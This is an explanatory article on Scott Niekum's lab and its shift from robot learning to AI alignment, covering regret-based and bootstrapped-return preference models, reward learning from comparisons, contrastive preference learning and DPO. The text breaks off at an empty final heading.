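# Scott Niekum's lab at UMass Amherst and its turn to AI alignment, 2022 to 2025

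## How did Niekum's group come to work on AI alignment?

Scott Niekum is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on reinforcement learning, robotics and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He directs the SCALAR lab (Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics). Until the summer of 2022, he ran a robotics lab at the University of Texas at Austin, where he and his students taught robots household tasks by demonstrating them. His group now also studies how people express preferences, what a learning algorithm should conclude from those preferences, and whether a language model's safety can be statistically guaranteed. The group collaborates on much of this work, especially with the researcher W. Bradley Knox.

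### Rewards, demonstrations and preferences

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and the agent adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to get a high total score. Suppose a robot has to clear a dinner table, and its designer awards one point for every plate that reaches the sink. The robot may well learn to throw the plates, since it loses no points for breaking them. The designer could add a five-point penalty for each broken plate, but that penalty would not cover broken glasses.

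With demonstrations, nobody has to write the score by hand. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, the algorithm trains a policy to copy what the person did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains the robot on it. This extra step is useful because the reward function still applies when somebody lays the table differently, whereas the copied movements may not. Both methods usually assume that the demonstrator is good at the task, which limits them when the demonstrator is not.

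Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less of the person, who only has to watch two short stretches of behaviour, or read two answers from a language model, and pick the better one. In its standard form, an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices and then trains the policy to score well on it. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible responses.

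### Amherst, Austin and back

Niekum first came to Amherst as a doctoral student and, according to his curriculum vitae, finished his PhD in September 2013 under Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. His dissertation was about robots that learn from unstructured demonstrations. His first journal article, in 2010, was closer to his present subject because it used genetic programming to search for reward functions. After two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, he started at Austin as an assistant professor in August 2015. He became an associate professor there in September 2021 and returned to Amherst a year later.

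UMass Amherst's *Board of Trustees Awards Faculty Members Tenure* (2023) lists Niekum among the new tenured associate professors. In October 2026, he described himself on his home page as a professor and an Amazon Scholar at Amazon Robotics. The university's directory entry, *Scott Niekum*, still listed him as an associate professor in July 2026, but it is probably out of date, since it also lists him as director of his old Austin lab.

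That Austin lab was the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL). Hodges (2017), in *New Faculty Profile*, described its researchers training robots for everyday jobs, from cleaning to assembling IKEA furniture. Niekum gave the example of a tennis swing, which even experts struggle to describe in code but any decent player can demonstrate. He hoped to see a pilot programme of teachable robots in Austin homes within five years. He told Hodges that the lab was also working on "strong probabilistic guarantees about how safe some policy is to deploy".

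PeARL's web page included the same aim among its three research questions, giving the examples of disposing of hazardous material and clearing a dinner table without collisions or spills. This kind of safety is physical, and a robot can be perfectly safe in this sense while pursuing the wrong goal. The later work kept the same form of requirement, a stated limit on the probability that a learned policy does something bad.

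### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The other half of the later programme, learning what people want from their comparisons, also builds on earlier work in Austin. Daniel Brown, a doctoral student in the lab from 2016 to 2020, led a series of papers on learning from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better. The first introduced a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). Brown, Wonjoon Goo, Prabhat Nagarajan and Niekum presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019.

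T-REX trains a neural network to assign rewards to the situations in each demonstration, so that better-ranked demonstrations come out with higher totals. It needs a formula connecting totals to rankings. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed rewards of clips A and B, the formula is

P(A ranks above B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

In the dinner table example, clip A shows the robot putting three plates safely in the sink, so R(A) = 3. In clip B it delivers four plates but breaks one, so R(B) = 4 − 5 = −1. The formula then gives clip A a probability of about 0.98 of ranking higher. During training the rewards are unknown, so the algorithm adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the rankings that people supplied.

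The method is attractive because the robot can end up better than its teachers. An agent that imitates mediocre demonstrations will be mediocre, but if the network has learned what separates the poor demonstrations from the middling ones, an agent trained on that reward can improve beyond the best of them. The network can also learn the wrong distinction. If the worst demonstrations happened to be slow, it may learn to reward speed and little else, and the mistake would not be apparent from the rankings alone.

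Two further papers by Brown and colleagues extended the idea. In October 2019 they removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Their algorithm clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to it, and ranks the results on the assumption that noisier behaviour is worse. In July 2020 they replaced the single learned reward function with a probability distribution over many reward functions that fit the comparisons. This makes it possible to estimate how badly a policy would do if one of the less favourable reward functions were the true one. By mid-2020, then, a PeARL student had already combined preferences with probabilistic safety for imitation learning.

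The alignment research is closely related to this work. T-REX and RLHF both fit a reward function to comparisons using a preference model, an assumed formula for how people compare. In June 2022, about three months before Niekum changed universities, he and lead author Knox posted a paper arguing that the usual formula is wrong because people seem to judge behaviour more by its regret (how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available) than by the rewards it collects along the way.

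### When the turn happened

The titles of Niekum's invited talks are the most detailed record of the change. Between November 2018 and January 2021 he gave the talk "Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics" eleven times. "Value alignment" first appears in the title of a July 2021 talk at an ICML workshop, "Quantifying Risk and Value Alignment of Policies". Brown, Niekum and two co-authors published *Value Alignment Verification*, a paper on testing whether an agent's values match a person's, at the main conference that month. In June 2022 Niekum spoke on "The Role of Guarantees in Value Alignment" at a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. In February 2023 he presented the work on preference models at the San Francisco Alignment Workshop, which was held at OpenAI according to his CV. On this evidence, the turn was under way at least a year before he left Texas.

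UMass Amherst's *CICS Announces the Hiring of Five New Faculty in 2022* (2022) introduced Niekum that August under the heading "Machine Learning x Robotics" and described algorithms for robot learners in real-world settings. It does not mention alignment, but that is weak evidence about what he was working on that summer, because hiring notices tend to reuse an existing biography and this one closely follows the wording Niekum had used in Austin.

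Niekum's stated aims changed in stages. His faculty page at Austin, *Scott Niekum*, gave the goal as getting personal robots into homes and workplaces with little help from experts. An early version of his UMass page widened this to "robots and other learning agents". It kept PeARL's three research questions almost word for word, but changed "robots" to "agents" in the one about safety and added the question "How can we ensure that inferred objectives are well-aligned with human desires?" On the current page, the first stated goal is to ensure that AI systems are "well-aligned with human objectives", in settings from large language models to robotics. The statement of purpose no longer mentions personal robots, although the lab's name still includes robotics.

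Niekum's teaching made a similar shift somewhat later. In spring 2024 he taught a graduate course, CS 690S, as Human-Centric Machine Learning. By spring 2026 the same course number was used for AI Alignment. In *CS 690S*, Niekum (2026) told students that the course would not adhere to any particular definition of alignment. Most sessions before the spring break cover behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning and four varieties of inverse reinforcement learning or its relatives, which would have been familiar to a PeARL student in 2018. The sessions from April onwards include mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network), red teaming, deception, and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). The lab's two specialities, models of human preference and performance guarantees for RLHF, have one session each.

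Funding was the slowest to change. When Niekum was in Austin, almost all his grants were for work on robots. They included $524,605 from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for safe robot learning from demonstration, $450,000 from the Air Force for a related project, and larger sums from the Army. Papers from SCALAR in 2023 still acknowledge the NSF, the Air Force and the Army. By June 2025, they acknowledge the NSF alongside the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-run future. In July 2026, they acknowledge the NSF and Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety research.

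The Air Force grant in the 2023 list ran to the end of 2022 and one of the Army grants to the end of 2023, so those acknowledgements reflect proposals that Niekum wrote in Texas. The later funders matter more, because they have an explicit interest in AI risk and chose to support the lab. The NSF, which has funded the lab throughout, now supports its alignment work too. The NSF's Robust Intelligence programme awarded UMass $599,969 for a project from September 2025 to August 2028 on what human preferences mean for AI alignment, with Niekum as principal investigator. The award's abstract criticises current RLHF methods for their strong assumptions about how to interpret preferences, a criticism that Knox and Niekum had made in 2022.

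Part of the group's turn to alignment was relabelling. Inverse reinforcement learning was always an attempt to infer what a person wants, so a researcher in the field could start calling it alignment without changing the work. But relabelling does not explain the group's work on language models or its new funders, which both date from the Amherst years. Most plausibly, the ideas came first, in Austin between 2019 and 2022, and the move to Amherst gave Niekum a new lab to organise around them.

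### His stated reasons

In his profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, Niekum argues that fixes applied after the fact will probably not be enough for every alignment problem, safety concern or social harm. He says many are easier to address while engineers are still designing the system, for example by using learning methods that take risk into account or by building models that support auditing. He considers waiting dangerous because by the time the harms appear, it will be too late to change the underlying technology or the habits of the people who build it.

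This is a fairly moderate argument about lock-in. The institute asked why he cared about "AI Existential Safety", and he answered without forecasting superintelligence or estimating the chance of human extinction. His argument would apply to a biased lending model as well as to a far more powerful system. The research interests he lists there are reward inference from preferences, probabilistic performance guarantees and efficient verification of alignment, all of which had appeared in his papers with Brown by 2021.

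Niekum has also taken part in the public debate about AI. In April 2017 he gave a banquet address titled "'But What About Skynet?': Separating Fact from Fiction in Artificial Intelligence". On 1 June 2023 NPR's *Morning Edition* interviewed him for a story on experts' "dire warning" about AI, and that September *Wired* quoted him in an article about the six months since Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development.

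### Students and the Reinforcement Learning Conference

By about 2024, seven doctoral students had graduated under Niekum's supervision, all of them at Austin. Their dissertations were mostly about teaching robots, and Brown's *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* was the closest to alignment. Three more students, Harshit Sikchi, Christina Yuan and Caleb Chuck, remained enrolled in Texas after he left, and UT Austin's *Scott Niekum* lists an adjunct post there alongside his UMass job. At Amherst, Sylee Dandekar and Yaswanth Chittepu started with him in autumn 2023. The group also continued to work on general reinforcement learning. Sikchi led two papers at a major machine learning conference in May 2024, one on a common mathematical treatment of reinforcement and imitation learning and the other on reaching goals from recorded data. Neither is strictly an alignment paper.

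Niekum also remained active in the wider field of reinforcement learning. He co-founded the Reinforcement Learning Conference, which first met at Amherst in August 2024. According to UMass Amherst, Amy Zhang of UT Austin, Eugene Vinitsky of New York University and Glenn Berseth of the Université de Montréal proposed the conference to Niekum and two UMass colleagues, Philip Thomas and Bruno Castro da Silva. All three Amherst organisers had been Barto's doctoral students, and Barto gave a keynote. The conference drew 550 researchers and accepted 115 of nearly 300 submissions. Niekum wanted a smaller gathering than the AI conferences with more than 15,000 attendees, and he used recommendation engines and robotics as examples when explaining why the subject needed one. A month before the conference, he helped organise an ICML workshop on models of human feedback for AI alignment.

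## How do people decide which of two behaviours is better?

T-REX and most work on RLHF use a formula that compares only the total reward in each stretch of behaviour. Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and four co-authors, including Niekum, argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this leaves out where the behaviour is heading. Knox and Hatgis-Kessell led the work as equal contributors, and the final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

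One of their examples is a pair of clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scraped car loses some reward and the car about to crash has lost none yet, so the first clip has the higher total reward. Most people would still choose the second.

### Partial return and regret

A segment is a short stretch of states and actions, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards within it. The partial return preference model is

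P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(return of 1 − return of 2).

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any difference x into a probability. When x is the difference between the two behaviours' totals, this is the T-REX formula rearranged, and equal totals give a probability of 50%.

Regret requires looking beyond the segment. The state value V(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it always acts optimally. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally after that. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, because a worse action throws away some of the reward that was on offer. Adding up these losses gives the segment's regret:

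regret = sum over all steps of [V(s) − Q(s, a)].

The regret preference model then favours the segment with less of it:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

If nothing in the task is random, regret reduces to the value of the start state minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the end state. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Suppose two agents each start five steps from the goal, where the state's value is −5. The first takes two steps towards the goal and the second takes two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. The first agent is now three steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second is seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2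 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a logistic(4), or about 98%, chance of being preferred.

The two models also differ in how they account for luck. A segment in which somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return. But buying the ticket was still a bad decision, and its regret is the same whether the ticket wins or loses.

### What unlimited preferences would reveal

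Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if, assuming people really do choose according to it, unlimited comparisons covering every pair of segments of a given length would always be enough to work out how the agent should behave. More exactly, any reward function that best fits those comparisons must have the same optimal policies as the true one, though the two functions may differ.

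The regret model is identifiable because regret cannot fall below zero. Only segments consisting entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so with unlimited data those segments rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every state. Any reward function that fits the data must rank the same segments highest, so it must have the same optimal actions. The proof allows for some inconsistency in people's choices, as long as they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

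The partial return model fails this test in some simple cases. One is a choice between a safe action worth nothing and a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, which makes it worth −0.5. Someone who judged strictly by partial return would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so no amount of data would show whether to gamble. Someone who judged by regret would rank the gamble above the safe action when the prize was 11, even in a segment where the gamble lost, and would reverse that ranking when the prize was 9.

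This failure affects only perfectly consistent judges. If people make more mistakes when two totals are close, their error rate shows how far apart the totals are, which can supply the missing information. Real annotators are inconsistent enough that the failure may matter little in practice.

The partial return model's other main failure, which noise does not fix, is that adding a constant to every reward leaves its preferences between segments of equal length unchanged. In the grid where every step has a reward of -1, adding 2 to every reward gives each step a reward of 1, and the best policy becomes to wander forever without reaching the goal. Yet the totals for two segments of equal length rise by the same amount, so the difference between them and the preference probability stay the same. From such data, an algorithm that uses the partial return model cannot distinguish a task of reaching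 the goal from a task of avoiding it. The problem can arise in any task whose length depends on what the agent does, which includes most tasks that end in success or failure. Researchers often give every episode a fixed length, and Knox and colleagues suspect they do so partly to avoid this problem. The regret model does not need fixed-length episodes, because adding the constant changes which actions are optimal and therefore changes the regrets.

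### The delivery study

Identifiability is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it isn't evidence that they do. This is hard to test because nobody can observe a person's reward function, so Knox and colleagues taught people a reward function.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. In the game, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares also hold a coin, worth $1, or a roadblock, which costs $1. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves in practice rounds. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to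 not hitting one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers knew the reward function, so they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and test which predicted people's choices better. They measured this with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the choices people actually made. Giving 50% every time scores 0.69, while the partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a person made. Regret therefore described people better, but a lot of their behaviour fits neither formula.

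A narrower test gives more convincing evidence of why regret did better. Knox and colleagues took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether the values of the start and end states still affected people's choices. They did, with a correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), which would not be expected if people only added up rewards.

The researchers also trained policies, since better predictions are only useful if they lead to better agents. They generated 100 random delivery tasks, used each preference model to create artificial preferences, and then used the same model to learn from them. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it was at least 90% of the way from random behaviour to the best possible. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with or without noise in the preferences. This comparison shows how each model would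 do if people's preferences followed it perfectly.

The two models performed more similarly on the human data. When the researchers split the 1,812 preferences into training sets of about 180 or more, both models always reached near-optimal performance, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. Its main advantage on this task was therefore that it needed fewer comparisons. These results somewhat understate the difference, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial return model. Without those pairs, the partial return model did worse than a policy acting at random.

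Using regret makes better use of the data but takes more computation, because the algorithm has to estimate optimal behaviour repeatedly during training as its guess about the reward function changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that was practical on a small grid. A later method, contrastive preference learning, avoids learning a reward function.

### Do people know what the best behaviour is?

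The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledged this and chose a game in which bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route is hard to find. Their participants must sometimes have been wrong, yet the regret model still performed better. But the game was played on a small grid, and the assumption becomes less plausible as tasks get harder. It is least plausible where people want an AI system because it can find better solutions than they can.

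The study also leaves open whether people were judging decisions or their outcomes. In the delivery game every action has a predictable result, and in such tasks regret is exactly the negative of the change in expected return, which is the rewards collected so far plus the value of where the agent ends up, minus the value of where it started. The two measures differ only when chance affects the result. If a lottery ticket wins, for example, the change in expected return is large and positive, but the regret of having bought the ticket is unchanged. The 2022 data therefore show that people look ahead to what a segment leads to, but cannot show whether they forgive bad luck.

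Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, later added tunnels to the game that send the van to a random exit. When they simply asked ten participants which path they preferred, change in expected return correctly predicted 67.8% of the choices and regret 65.9%. The difference is far too small, and the participants far too few, to settle which predicts people's choices better.

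Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University, who are not part of Niekum's group, objected more directly to the assumption about what people know. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the person's own estimate of the end state's value.

The estimate can be wrong. In one example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. The person prefers that it go left, wrongly believing that it will leave by the left edge and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. Given that the edge is actually a dead end, an algorithm that assumes regret can explain this preference only by inferring that the person finds going left rewarding in itself. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to the person's estimate of the left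 edge and still learn that the goal is the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that goals can be separated from beliefs in this way if two axioms hold. One requires people's choices between segments to be consistent with some picture of the future in which a segment's effects eventually fade. They also simulated two people who had the same goal for a robot on a 5-by-5 grid, except that one believed the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to do this accurately, but the problem was made deliberately difficult by excluding pairs of segments that end in the same state. Such pairs make learning faster because the person's estimate of what happens next is the same for both segments and cancels out.

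Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return model is also safer to assume by mistake. If people actually judge by partial return, an algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return will still recover their goals, since it can set all the estimates to zero. An algorithm that assumes regret may not. But Marklund and Van Roy found that an algorithm using any of the three models can learn the wrong reward function if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the task.

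Whether their proposal solves the problem therefore depends on how real people choose, since the researchers programmed their simulated people to choose by bootstrapped return. The delivery study does little to decide between the two models, because bootstrapped return and regret predict the same preferences when chance plays no part, beliefs are accurate and the behaviours share a starting point. For complex tasks, where accurate beliefs are unlikely, bootstrapped return seems the more sensible assumption to start from, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts it.

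### Fitting people to the model

The tunnels were a follow-up to a larger set of experiments in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to fit a formula, rather than looking for one that fits people, as is usual. They wanted to change how participants reported what they wanted without changing what they wanted. Niekum's part in this work is slightly unclear. The January 2025 version of the paper lists him as an author, but the version published in 2026 does not, although the current text still acknowledges his lab.

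The researchers showed people each segment's partial return or regret next to it, with about 40 people per group. This requires knowing the reward function, so it only works as a proof of concept. They also trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people per group, and repeated this with a test in an unfamiliar space game. Finally, with nine people per group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". The table gives the share of choices that the target model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers were trying to influence.

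| Intervention | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity and training people in the same game both worked. Every attempt to move people towards partial return succeeded, even by changing a few words, but attempts to move them towards regret failed in the new game and with the new question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and participants reported finding it harder to focus. There was also less room to move people towards regret, because the control groups already leaned that way. In all four experiments, regret predicted the control group's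 choices better than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result with new participants. Those who had trained in the original game also agreed more with the regret rule, rating their agreement at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

Training people to follow a preference model did not always produce a better agent. In the original game, training them to follow regret helped the regret-based algorithm, but the partial-return algorithm still performed poorly after people were trained to follow partial return. The likely cause is a wrong constant in the learned reward, which can make the agent avoid the goal instead of reaching it. Comparisons in which one van finishes early while the other keeps driving can rule out the wrong constant, but the researchers had chosen most segments at random, so the data included few of them. Adding 50 artificial comparisons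 of this kind improved the results.

The samples were small and unusually attentive. In the experiment that changed the question, comprehension checks removed 33 of 60 participants. Outside a game whose reward function the researchers have taught participants, it would also be hard to confirm that training had not changed people's goals.

### Beliefs about the agent

Regret compares an agent's actions on the assumption that it will act optimally afterwards, which an annotator may have good reason to doubt. Walking along a cliff edge may be the fastest route for an agent that never slips, but a clumsy agent should stay well away. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that preferences depend on what annotators believe the agent can do, as well as on what they want. Sylee Dandekar, one of Niekum's students at Amherst,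 led the work, and Knox was a co-author.

The researchers asked what annotators believe about how the agent will act, and what they ought to believe. They proved a limit on how much worse the final policy can be when an annotator's beliefs differ from an ideal set, and the limit depends on the size of that difference. In simulations on a grid, it was often a mistake for annotators to assume that the agent would act optimally. This counts against the regret model as a standard for annotators to follow, at least when the agent has limited abilities. A bootstrapped return could accommodate an annotator's doubts, because its value estimate can reflect whatever future the annotator imagines.

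Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with human participants to find out whether beliefs about an agent's abilities affect real preferences. Simple interventions could change these beliefs, and the beliefs affected participants' preferences. Developers could therefore improve their data by telling annotators what an agent can and cannot do. But an agent's abilities change during training, so developers would have to decide which stage to describe.

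## What do learning algorithms recover if people judge by regret?

If people judge behaviour by regret, most RLHF systems rest on a wrong assumption, because they fit a reward function using the partial return model. Yet they work well. To explain this, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the training recovers something other than a reward function, but that the substitute usually serves the same purpose. Knox was the lead author and Niekum the last author of the paper, which appeared in 2024 at AAAI, a general AI conference.

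### Mistaking advantage for reward

The two preference models have the same form. Each adds up a score, g, over the steps of a segment:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2).

g is the reward for the step in the partial return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. A standard algorithm fits g to people's choices in the same way whichever model the developer assumes, so if people choose by regret, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. A developer who assumes partial return then treats this approximation as a reward function and trains an agent to maximize its total.

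With the exact advantage, this mistake does not harm the final policy. No advantage is above zero, so an agent that receives advantages as rewards can earn a total of at most zero, and it reaches zero only by taking a best action every time. The same policies are therefore optimal for the advantage and for the original reward.

The advantage can even be easier to learn from than the original reward. In the grid where each step scores −1 until the agent reaches the goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and another one coming back. The advantage therefore penalizes a wrong turn immediately, whereas under the original reward both steps score −1 and the agent has to find out by trial and error which one leads to the goal. Knox and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on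 100 small grid tasks and found that it learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

Even so, the reinforcement learning is unnecessary. An agent that already knows the advantage function can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state, which Knox and colleagues call acting greedily.

### Errors about when to stop

In practice the network learns only an approximation, and the most important error is a constant shift in every value of g. The data don't determine this constant, just as they don't for rewards under the partial return model, so the best action in a state may have a value of 1.5 or −1.5 instead of 0.

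Suppose the error in the grid example is +1.5. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that treats these scores as rewards will never finish, because it gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth. A greedy agent still moves towards the goal, because 1.5 is higher than −0.5. If the error is −1.5, every round trip loses points, so the first agent will end the task as soon as possible. This works in the grid, but a patrol robot is supposed to keep going.

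Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that how the two methods compare would depend on the best available loop, meaning a stretch of behaviour that ends in the state where it began. If the learned scores in that loop add up to more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards will avoid ending the task, and if the sum is negative, it will try to end it. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the agent should finish the task.

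Knox and colleagues checked the prediction in 1,080 runs, which combined 90 small grid tasks with three dataset sizes (10, 100 and 1,000 preferences), two segment lengths, and preferences with and without noise. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. The prediction is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for preventing one, because they could not say what makes the best loop positive or negative. They generated all the preferences from the regret model, so the runs show what happens if people judge by regret but don't test whether they do.

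A partial remedy is to extend any segment in which the task ends early with steps where nothing happens and the reward is zero. This gives the network a fixed point for its scale. Across 30 grid tasks, it moved the score of the best action closer to zero, though not all the way. Subtracting the highest score in each state would remove the error completely, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policy if people actually judge by partial return.

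On average, the mistaken assumption did little damage in these experiments. Knox and colleagues warned against trusting the partial return model on this basis, because the bias for or against ending a task is arbitrary and often appears even with the remedy. They considered this especially important because, in 2023, RLHF was the main safeguard on large language models.

### Rereading how chatbots learn

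The same analysis explains an odd choice in how developers trained the first chatbots with RLHF. A conversation has many turns, and the benefit of a good reply, such as a clarifying question, may come only later. Reinforcement learning normally handles this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. But the developers of ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow trained their models to maximise the score of the current reply alone, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody had explained this choice. The data couldn't justify it either, because annotators compared single replies, and when segments are one step long, the partial return model yields the same reward function whatever the discount factor is.

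If the score is an advantage, the discount factor stops mattering. The best achievable total from any later state is zero, so discounting it changes nothing. Choosing the reply with the highest score is the right policy for the whole conversation, because the score already includes the reply's effect on later turns. The developer runs the same code and gets the same model, but no longer needs the unexplained assumption.

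Here a single action is a whole reply. Language models produce replies one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often treat generating each token as an action in a reinforcement learning problem too, but the person responds only after the reply is complete.

Both interpretations lead to the same code, so the success of these chatbots is not evidence for one over the other. The regret interpretation also depends on annotators thinking ahead. If an annotator marks down a clarifying question because it does not answer the request, the score will not reflect the better answer that would have followed. The choice of interpretation would affect the code if developers wanted a reward function that they could reuse over many turns. The regret model would then require the algorithm from the delivery study, which takes more computation, and in 2023 nobody knew how to run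 it at the scale of a language model.

### Contrastive preference learning

Another way to use the regret model is to learn the policy directly. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov et al., 2023), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, introduced a method for doing this in tasks with many steps. It was mainly a Stanford project. Joey Hejna led it, and Rafael Rafailov proposed the link between advantages and probabilities that the method relies on. Harshit Sikchi, Niekum's student in Austin, worked on the theory and ran experiments, and Niekum and Knox were among the advisers.

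The derivation starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns reward and also a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy π* in this setting is somewhat random, and it chooses better actions more often according to an exact rule that Brian Ziebart proved in 2010:

π*(a|s) = e^(A*(s, a)/α), or equivalently A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

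Here π*(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and A* is the optimal advantage, which in this setting also takes account of the bonus. The rule means that anyone who knows the optimal policy also knows the advantage, and the reverse. Hejna and colleagues could therefore replace every advantage in the regret model with a log-probability:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(α × [sum of log π(a|s) over segment 1 − sum of log π(a|s) over segment 2]).

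The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log logistic(α × [sum of log π(a|s) over the preferred segment − sum of log π(a|s) over the rejected segment]).

The full version also applies a discount factor to later steps. Suppose α is 1 and each segment has two actions. The current policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. It gives those in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.05. The formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the loss is about 0.22. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

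This method needs no reward model because the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. It needs no reinforcement learning because the algorithm fits those probabilities to a fixed set of comparisons, much as it would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. The agent does not have to try out actions, and the algorithm does not have to estimate long-run values. The method also removes the problem of the unknown constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one and adding a constant to all their logarithms would change their sum.

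Hejna and colleagues proved that, with unlimited preferences generated by the regret model, the method recovers the optimal policy. With limited data, very different policies can fit equally well. Suppose a state offers three actions and people have compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these data perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. To discourage such policies, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, which gives a lower loss to policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

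### DPO as the one-step case

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others had introduced earlier in 2023, is a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues showed that it is a special case of their method. DPO treats a prompt as the state s and a whole response as the only action, so nothing follows the response and its advantage is simply

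A*(s, a) = r(s, a) − V*(s).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so V*(s) is the same for each and cancels in the comparison. This leaves the difference between their rewards, as in the partial return model.

DPO also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the language model as it was before preference training. With that penalty, the advantage becomes α log[π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)]. Putting this into the loss for a preferred response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻ gives

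loss = −log logistic(α log[π(a⁺|s)/μ(a⁺|s)] − α log[π(a⁻|s)/μ(a⁻|s)]),

which is the DPO loss, except that DPO's inventors write β for α. Because the two preference models agree in the one-step case, DPO's success does not favour either of them. Preferences between conversations of several turns could tell them apart, but in 2023 Hejna and colleagues knew of no such dataset for language models.

### How well did it work?

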